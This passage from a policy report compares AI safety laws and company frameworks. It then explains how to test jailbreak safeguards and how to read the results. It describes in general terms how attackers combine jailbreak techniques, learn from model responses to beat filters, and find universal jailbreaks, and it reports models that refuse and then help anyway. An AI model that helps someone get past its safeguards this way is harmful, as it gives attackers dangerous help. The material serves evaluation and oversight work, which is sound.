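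A code of practice, published in final form in July 2025, supplies some of this detail. Providers may use it to show that they comply until the EU adopts formal technical standards, and a provider that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The code's Safety and Security chapter lists cyber offense among four risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed that summer, and Meta refused.

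Signatories agree to make their safeguards sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaking, and to assess how easily someone could get around them. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the provider searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could let providers skip many independent tests while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a provider that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

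The code doesn't define "sufficiently robust". Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and agrees not to release a model that fails them. This is close to a duty to reach a measured level, but the provider proposes the level. The AI Office receives a full report on each model, but the public gets at most a summary, and Article 55 protects trade secrets in what providers submit.

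The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay", which start when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. The power to evaluate is probably more useful than the fines for measuring safeguards, because the Commission could hire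 people to attack a provider's filter without relying on the provider's own results.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they reserve their main duties and largest fines for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They don't cover a reseller or deployer that uses a model somebody else trained. In the coding assistant example, the laws wouldn't require the deployer to report anything, even though it might be the only company that knows who the attacker is.

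California's law has applied since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

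SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to test its safeguards by attacking them. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" reducing risks and using outsiders to check whether its measures work. A developer can also weaken its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the public may learn of the change up to 30 days after it takes effect.

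The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general could seek a penalty if, for example, a developer kept advertising a test score for a catastrophic risk after its own staff had shown that the score was wrong.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical. The wording differs slightly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. That phrase might make it harder for developers to comply by only promising to take appropriate steps, but no court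 has interpreted it.

Earlier drafts of the New York law required outside audits. The final version dropped that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). But the law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says these rules could require more reporting, such as information after a critical incident. The office might therefore be able, without a new statute, to ask for some of what a good misuse report contains, such as the date of the first flag and the number of blocked requests.

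#### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, becoming the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The statute gives no later date for incident reports, so that duty appears to start in 2027.

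The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor needs access to staff with expertise in frontier model safety, and the developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may make the auditor read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking.

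The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

This audit checks compliance and doesn't require attacking a model. If a company promises in its framework to run a jailbreak test before each release, the auditor can check that the test took place without repeating it or judging whether it was difficult enough. A good auditor may notice that the test was trivial and can recommend improvements to how the company ensures compliance, but a company with weak safeguards and orderly records could still pass.

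#### The four laws compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered? | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
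| Must safeguards be tested under attack? | The Act requires attacks on the model; the code extends this to safeguards | No express duty | No express duty | No express duty |
| Must an outsider test them? | Usually, for signatories of the code | No, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Same as California | No, but an outsider must audit compliance each year |
| Who sees the result? | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public gets a summary | The public gets a summary | The public gets a summary and a redacted audit report |
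| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum main penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York |
| Minimum level of robustness? | No fixed level | None | None | None |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. They exempt incident reports from public records requests. The public will see only anonymized totals, which California is due to publish from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. These totals won't show which company had the incidents, so they would be of little use for comparing providers.

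For a provider with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine is $600 million, while the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. The better filter in the earlier example cost $2 million a year. A provider that promised that filter in its framework but didn't use it would save money even after paying the maximum first fine, unless the state counted several violations or a court used the broken promise as evidence of negligence. None of the state laws lets a victim sue over a violation, but they don't remove other legal remedies, so the hospital could still try to cite a violation in an ordinary negligence case.

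Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere. That is a reasonable prediction for large developers, since a company that has to report to New York within 72 hours gains little from waiting another 12 days to tell California.

### Why most misuse stays outside the reporting rules

The states require reports of a "critical safety incident", but the definition excludes nearly all the cases that providers describe in their threat reports. For an attack by a customer, the relevant part is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident in which the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological,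 radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

The hospital attack fails this test because the harm was too small, at $20 million and no injuries, and because a person directed it. Even a $2 billion loss would fail the test if a person directed the attack. The definition treats expert help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk even if a human does everything else, but it doesn't do the same for expert help with a cyberattack.

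The Russian campaign that Anthropic reported in September 2026 comes a little closer to the definition, because a lawyer could argue that its scheduled thefts from cloud storage ran without meaningful oversight. But people chose each target, and nothing Anthropic published suggests property damage above $1 billion. A customer who released a self-spreading agent and left it unsupervised would fit the definition much better, if the damage was large enough.

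The EU's code covers more. A ransomware attack on a European hospital could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days, or even as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which it must report within two. The disruption has to be irreversible, so the attack would probably not fall into the second category if the hospital restored its systems from backups. In either case, the provider can report the attack only if it learns that its model was involved, which may never happen.

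The same limits make it uncertain whether a state can enforce a provider's promises about ordinary hacking. Companies' frameworks usually cover cyberattacks, and the state laws penalize a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. But the statutes define a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A provider that ignored its promise to review ransomware flags could argue that this part was voluntary. The state could answer that the provider published it as one framework and must follow all of it. Both readings seem plausible, and it would help if legislators settled the question before a company relies on the ambiguity.

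### Federal rules in the United States

Congress has not overridden any of the three state laws, though several drafts would have done so. A June proposal from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Stan reports that the Senate's September draft would also have displaced state AI laws. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

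Another executive order, issued on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary federal review of advanced models, though it may not be fully voluntary in practice. A Senate bill would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Also in June, the government restricted access to Fable 5, showing that it could act against a model already on sale.

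Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. This deadline falls a full year before the audits in Illinois begin. With so little time, developers may have little more than a signed contract by then. No statute sets a fine for missing the deadline, so the White House would probably have to rely on its influence over exports and government contracts to enforce it.

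#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is inquiring into possible deception by AI companies. It doesn't need a new AI statute to do this because federal law has banned unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

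This approach makes voluntary promises partly enforceable. No federal law requires a provider to run a cyber classifier, but a provider that exaggerates how well its classifier works could face a federal deception claim, much like California's claim against OpenAI.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under the general ban on deception. It typically obtains an order against further deception, and fines can follow if the company breaks that order. The ban also applies to what companies claim about their safeguards, not how well the safeguards perform, so a provider could comply by either improving its filter or toning down its advertising.

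#### The bills before Congress

Three bills would do more than police companies' claims: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with Trahan among its first cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have set uniform national rules for risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Trahan later revised it. Hashim and colleagues compare the revised bill with the other two. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

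The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. MONITOR would require approval before release. If the regulator refused to approve any model whose safeguards failed a particular test, that test would in practice set a minimum level of robustness, even if the law didn't specify one. None of the three bills has passed, so their deadlines, fines and coverage may still change.

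Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous release. By contrast, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants the government to set mandatory safety standards and independent auditors to check models. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition argues that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

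### The United Kingdom

The British government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It has not yet passed such a law, so Britain has no equivalent of the duties in the table. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, often before release, but it relies on companies to give it access. Its work can produce much better evidence about a safeguard than a published framework does, but it creates no duty for the provider to meet a standard.

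### What companies promise in their frameworks

The state laws mostly hold companies to their own plans, so the laws' effect depends largely on what those plans contain. Many of the plans go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leading AI companies agreed to publish frameworks and set thresholds for severe risks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

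*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 51 percent, so companies could improve greatly by copying one another but would still fall well short of meeting all the criteria.

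| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks, including safeguards against misuse | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight largely absent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive for risk. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also avoided firm commitments on major decisions, such as pausing development, by using phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". A regulator would struggle to enforce such promises under SB 53, and Stelling and colleagues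 note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

These scores measure what the documents contain. A company would score well if it wrote down excellent plans and ignored them, and badly if it had good safeguards but a thin framework. Anthropic's score of 34 percent therefore doesn't show how many attacks its safeguards stop, or even that they are better than Cohere's. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and that scoring involves subjective judgment.

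The leading companies got somewhat better marks in a more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on evidence gathered up to June 3. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. xAI got a D, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral each got an F.

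Anthropic's B− doesn't show an improvement on its 34 percent, because Stelling and colleagues scored companies against practices in much older industries, while the Index's reviewers chose how to weigh the evidence. Both assessments found that Anthropic has the best framework, but they aren't fully independent, because the Index divides frameworks into the same four parts. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

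Both assessments found that companies had weakened their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all softened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors did. The Index also reports that the leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits and recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its internal safety advisers.

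Companies had reasons apart from the law to rewrite their pledges. A developer that pauses alone loses customers, and the pause may achieve little if its rivals continue. But a legal duty to follow their own frameworks gives companies another reason, since they can't be fined for breaking a pledge they have withdrawn. Mistral's result also shows how little outsiders can learn about compliance in Europe from public documents. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to deal with the AI Office, which could in principle hold a detailed plan that the Index's reviewers never saw.

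### Whether the law should set a number

The best reason to require a measured level of robustness is that a company can't weaken the requirement by editing a document. The requirement would also treat competitors alike. At present, a provider that spends more on its filter and promises more in its framework takes on more legal risk than one that does neither.

Legislators nevertheless have good reasons to hesitate. There is no agreed test, and new jailbreaks appear much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A provider could train its filter on the official questions and do no better against real attackers. It could also reach almost any target by blocking more harmless requests, unless the law limited how many it could block. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the best existing practices combined score only 28 percent on analyzing risks and setting thresholds, which suggests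 that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do this well. They score 75 percent on governance, so lawmakers could require audits and clear lines of responsibility now by copying what some companies already do.

A more practical step would be to make each provider state its own measurable target. The study calls such a target a key control indicator and pairs it with a measure of how dangerous the model is. In its framework, a provider might promise that once a model can write working exploits without help, the provider's filter will block at least 95 percent of harmful requests in a named test. If the filter then blocked only 90 percent, an Illinois auditor would probably have to report a material deviation. The Illinois law already makes auditors report such deviations, but it doesn't require providers to promise a number.

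## How to specify a safeguard test

A provider's promise to block 95 percent of harmful requests means very little unless the provider also specifies which requests count, who sends them and which of its products must block them. Otherwise, it could reach 95 percent on crude requests that no serious attacker would use. An evaluator should settle these points before testing begins, so that nobody can change them later to fit the result.

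### Making a claim testable

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are good enough. The Institute also wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or review what the developer gathered.

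The Institute suggests first rewriting usage policies as requirements. A ban on malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. No test could show that a provider meets this requirement, because a single successful attack would violate it and no number of failed attempts can rule one out. In a later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute therefore asks what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk.

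Suppose a provider says that its safeguards against cyberattacks are strong. A testable version, with invented numbers, might read:

> On October 1, through the standard API, a person who has never written malware and has 40 hours and $1,000 to spend will get usable help with at most 10 of these 200 ransomware requests. On the same day, the safeguards will block at most 0.5 percent of ordinary programming requests.

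This names the harm, the attacker, the product and the pass mark, and each of them can change the result.

**The harm.** *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization FAR.AI, tested models with 72 requests in each of five areas, including cyberattacks. Half were plainly malicious, and the other half asked for technical content that is harmful whatever the user's stated purpose. The researchers left out requests that become innocent when the user deletes the motive, such as asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. This makes the answers easier to score, but a test made up of unmistakably harmful requests would not show whether a provider can catch attackers who ask for harmless-looking components, as the malware developers OpenAI described in 2025 did.

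**The attacker.** *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Passing a test against this attacker doesn't show whether a provider's safeguards would stop an intelligence service like the one behind the Russian campaign.

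**The product.** *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, recommends reporting results for each major way a company offers a model, because safeguards may differ between platforms and access tiers. Results can also depend on the model's settings. Timm and colleagues ran most models at high reasoning effort, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. A jailbreak that works at high effort is strong evidence of a weakness, but one that fails might still work at a lower setting.

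One way to set the pass mark is to compare the time an attacker would lose to the safeguards with the time the model would save. Suppose a novice needs 200 hours to build working ransomware alone and 80 hours with an unrestricted model. If getting past the safeguards takes 50 hours, the model still saves the novice 70 hours. If it takes more than 120 hours, the novice would finish sooner without the model, so 120 hours is a sensible pass mark. Clymer and colleagues give a fuller calculation that also estimates how long different attackers would keep trying and how likely they are to succeed.

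### What each measure hides

| Measure | Definition | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful requests that the system declines, usually when the user asks plainly | What happens if the user disguises the request or repeats it |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts with a stated set of jailbreaks that produce the harmful content | Which attacks the tester left out, and how much each answer would help an attacker |
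| Universal jailbreaks found | Number of jailbreaks that each work on at least a stated share of the harmful requests | How hard the tester looked, and whether the jailbreaks are variations on one trick |
| Expert hours to the first one | Time a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak | The tester's skill and tools, and the fact that others can copy the jailbreak for nothing |
| Cost to jailbreak | Average spending needed to find a universal jailbreak | Labor and software, if the estimate counts only API fees |
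| False-positive rate | Share of harmless requests that the safeguards block | How many people that is, and whose work it interrupts |
| Detection delay | Time from the first harmful request until the provider notices | Misuse that the provider never notices |
| Time to repair | Time from learning of a weakness until a fix works on every affected product | Whether the fix also stops slightly different attacks |

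A user can repeat a request that a model refuses 95 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user who tried 14 times would probably get an answer. When Timm and colleagues measured how models respond without any jailbreak, they sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if any response passed their checks.

An attack success rate depends heavily on the choice of attacks. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn that well-known tricks such as role-play tend to dominate test sets, and that a model can seem to improve because the tester changed the attacks. They propose sorting attacks by how they work and sampling from every group. They also test each system on plain requests and then on the same requests in disguise, and use the difference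 to measure the effect of the disguise.

The number of universal jailbreaks found in a test depends on the threshold for calling a jailbreak universal and on how testers search. Anthropic has described the most worrying kind as one that extracts detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions in a field, whereas Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75 percent of requests. Against the same model, they found 18 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 231 among 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester. A jailbreak that yields minor help also counts equally with one that yields a complete attack, and Anthropic points out that there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

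The hours experts need to break a safeguard are closer to the effort an attacker would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two models, released six months apart, where one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of request. The Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a test that recorded only whether the experts eventually succeeded would have given both models the same result.

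Timm and colleagues estimate an attacker's costs by multiplying the price of one attempt by the number of jailbreaks the attacker would try and the number of attempts needed to check each one. They assume that the attacker tries each jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half of them, and tests the rest on about 100 more. For one model, finding a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks would cost $581 under these assumptions, or about $6,200 if the attacker skipped the quick first check. The models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions, so the estimates are much more reliable for comparing models than as actual prices. The researchers also assume that the attacker already has their software.

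A provider can calculate detection delay only for misuse it has found. If it finds half of its attackers within a day and never finds the rest, its average delay is a day or less. It is better to have testers run agreed attacks from accounts that the monitoring team can't distinguish from ordinary ones, and count the attacks the team misses. The same testers can check a repair by trying variations of the original jailbreak, since a filter may block only the original wording.

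### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | about 50,000 | about 50,100 |
| Allowed | 5 | about 9,950,000 | about 9,950,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

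Only about one blocked request in 530 is harmful, even though the filter misjudges a small percentage of all requests. A provider that banned every account with a blocked request would mostly ban honest customers. Reading each blocked request for one minute would take more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. Providers therefore look for repeated flags and other signs of misuse before they act against an account.

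Harmful requests are so rare that a provider can't measure how many its filter misses by sampling ordinary traffic. About one in 2 million allowed requests is harmful, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would almost certainly find none and might conclude that the filter was perfect. Testers have to send harmful requests of their own to find out how many get through.

Lowering the false-positive rate doesn't always let more attacks through. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test with 398 prompts about dangerous biology, which models should refuse at least for the general public, and 144 harmless prompts, which they should answer. One company made its model refuse almost 30 percent more of the dangerous prompts without refusing more of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts that cautious models refused were mostly close to dangerous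 subjects, so a tester whose only harmless requests were about recipes and holiday plans would miss most of the false positives that matter. A test of a cyber filter should therefore include requests that people who defend networks make in their work.

### What finding nothing proves

Suppose testers draw 3,000 attacks independently from a large pool, and every one fails. The true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 0.1 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

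If the success rate is at most 0.1 percent, an attacker would need at least 1,000 attempts on average. At $10 per attempt, the expected cost of the first success is at least $10,000. Some attackers will succeed for less. At a rate of exactly 0.1 percent, an attacker who spent only $1,000 would have a nearly 10 percent chance of succeeding.

The rule also limits what a small test of false positives can prove. A model that answers all 144 of SecureBio's harmless prompts could still wrongly refuse about 2 percent of similar prompts. To show that the rate is below 0.5 percent, a tester would need about 600 harmless prompts and no wrong refusals.

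The bound covers only attacks like those in the pool. If the 3,000 attacks were small changes to one role-play script, the test would show little more than that this script fails. Timm and colleagues correct their cost estimates for such similarity by giving less weight to successful jailbreaks that share most of their parts.

The calculation is also wrong if the attacker learns from failed attempts. Suppose a jailbreak has three parts with ten options each, and only one of the 1,000 combinations works. An attacker guessing at random needs 1,000 attempts on average, which cost $10,000. But if the system's responses reveal when one part is right, the attacker can solve the parts one at a time, in at most 30 attempts costing $300. The safeguards are identical in both cases, and a test that used only random guesses would greatly overstate the cost of beating them.

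Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running them against every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. For two models that resisted everything they tried, they estimated that a universal jailbreak in any one area, if one existed, would cost an attacker using their method at least $14,200. One of these models was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has gotten that model to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict the test results, since Timm and colleagues never claimed to cover every method, but a provider would mislead people if it quoted $14,200 as the cost of breaking its model.

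### Testing with and without safeguards

A model may fail to produce working ransomware because its safeguards stopped it or because it is unable to write any. In the second case, the provider may have nothing to stop misuse when it releases a more capable model. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that companies should report tests of the model both with and without its safeguards.

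| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Unprotected model can do the task** | The safeguards prevent real harm, and a bypass would be serious | The product gives attackers dangerous help |
| **Unprotected model can't do the task** | Little present danger, and the safeguards may not have faced a hard test | Little present danger, but a stronger model needs better safeguards |

The unprotected model also provides a standard for scoring. Clymer and colleagues score an answer 1 if it is as helpful as the unprotected model's and 0 if it is useless. Without that comparison, a tester might attribute a vague answer to the safeguards when the model would have given it anyway.

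Outsiders can't usually buy an unprotected model. Bowen and colleagues had no access to one, so they estimated the models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards. This is a reasonable way to estimate knowledge, but it reveals much less about whether a model can carry out a whole attack. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received. An evaluator who gets only the protected product should report that limit too, because a low success rate on that product can't show how much harm a bypass would cause.

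### Testing the whole system, repeatedly

Developers test safeguards one at a time to find out which part failed, and together to find problems that appear only in combination, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). Multiplying the separate failure rates gives the combined rate only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose a filter misses 5 percent of harmful requests, and the model, tested without the filter, answers 10 percent of harmful requests. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5 percent of harmful requests get through both. If the model answers every harmful request that the filter misses, 5 percent get through. Attackers look for requests that get past both safeguards, such as encoded text that the filter can't read but the model can.

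Some safeguards, such as account bans, are awkward to include in the same test, because testers who kept getting banned would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting testers keep their accounts but telling them each time they would have been banned. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. If that takes five hours and a tester would have been banned eight times, the evaluator adds 40 hours to the tester's time.

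The tested system also has to match the one customers use. In the coding assistant example, the deployer adds its own instructions and perhaps its own filter, so a test of the provider's standard API may underrate or overrate the assistant's safeguards. A model that can run programs and use websites may need a separate test, since Timm and colleagues tested only written answers.

Even a thorough result can soon be out of date. In the roughly three months SecureBio spent finishing its test, it saw one company's model refuse more dangerous prompts, two other companies' models refuse fewer, and a fourth company's model barely change. A report should therefore give the test dates. The provider should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, a filter or an access rule, and when somebody publishes a new kind of attack.

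Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical provider that updates its filters every 24 hours and keeps paying people to attack them after release. They allow it one month, an illustrative figure, to correct a growing risk. The provider therefore has to act while the risk is still low enough to stay under the limit for another month. If it waited until a test showed that the risk was too high, attackers would have up to a month to exploit the weakness.

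To detect whether a provider has trained on the test questions, SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody and checks whether models do worse on those. It also gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't work out which tasks to fix.

### Errors in judging answers

Testers use another AI model to judge whether each answer was harmful, because thousands of answers are usually too many for experts to read. A judge that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will make mistakes, because the tested model can refuse and then provide the harmful content anyway.

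In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) reviewed 110 of ChatGPT's answers by hand and found several that refused a request but then helped with it. In one, the chatbot declined to help suppress political dissidents, then described how a surveillance system could identify protest organizers. Three other refusals came with code for a narrower version of what the user had asked for. GPT-5, used as the judge, agreed with the human reviewer on 84.5 percent of answers under general instructions, and on 92.7 percent when instructed to count a refusal followed by real help as help.

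The opposite mistake is to count an answer that looks harmful but is wrong. A confident explanation of how to break into a server is of little use if the commands don't work. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Testers can often check whether malware works by running it on an isolated machine. They can't safely try out a biological weapon, so those tests depend more on expert opinion.

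Experts disagree too. Two specialists rated each technical request used by Timm and colleagues, and their ratings of the chemistry and explosives requests often differed because some of that information has ordinary uses. People also make clear mistakes. The researchers re-examined 84 answers on which their automated judge and a human had disagreed. Without knowing which decision came from the human, they reversed the human's decision on 18.

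After those corrections, the automated judge had wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless answers and missed 23.6 percent of harmful ones. The misses make models look safer than they are. Suppose a jailbreak works on 90 percent of requests. A judge that misses 23.6 percent of the successes would record a rate of about 69 percent, below the 75 percent threshold the study uses to count a jailbreak. The judge did better on cyberattacks, where it missed 11.4 percent of harmful answers, so the same jailbreak would meet the threshold there.

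Missed successes also weaken a result of zero. If the judge overlooks 23.6 percent of successes, 3,000 recorded failures count as only about 2,300. The upper bound rises to 0.13 percent, and the minimum expected cost falls from $10,000 to about $7,600. Even this correction is uncertain for a well-defended model, because all the confirmed successes in the researchers' sample came from the two weaker models of the four, so the judge's miss rate on the two stronger ones is unknown.

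When a model resists nearly all attacks, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real successes. If 3 of 3,000 attacks succeed and the judge wrongly flags 2.3 percent of the rest, it will report about 70 successes, nearly all of them false. An expert should read every reported success in such a test, along with a random sample of the reported failures.

A judge may also be accurate overall but unreliable for one type of attack, for example because it can't read answers in code. Maple and colleagues, who develop tests for the industry group MLCommons, decided in February 2026 not to publish comparative results because they knew their judges' average accuracy but not their accuracy for each type of attack. They couldn't tell whether a low score reflected a weak model or errors by the judge.

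## How to run a comparative test and read its results

A customer, insurer or regulator may want to know which provider has the best safeguards. To find out, a tester has to send every model the same harmful requests, use the same attacks on each, judge the answers by the same rules and run the tests at about the same time. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, is a well-documented example of such a comparison.

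### How the leaderboard works

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of the techniques, because providers tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. Software then combined them into complete attacks. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 without tailoring them to a particular model.

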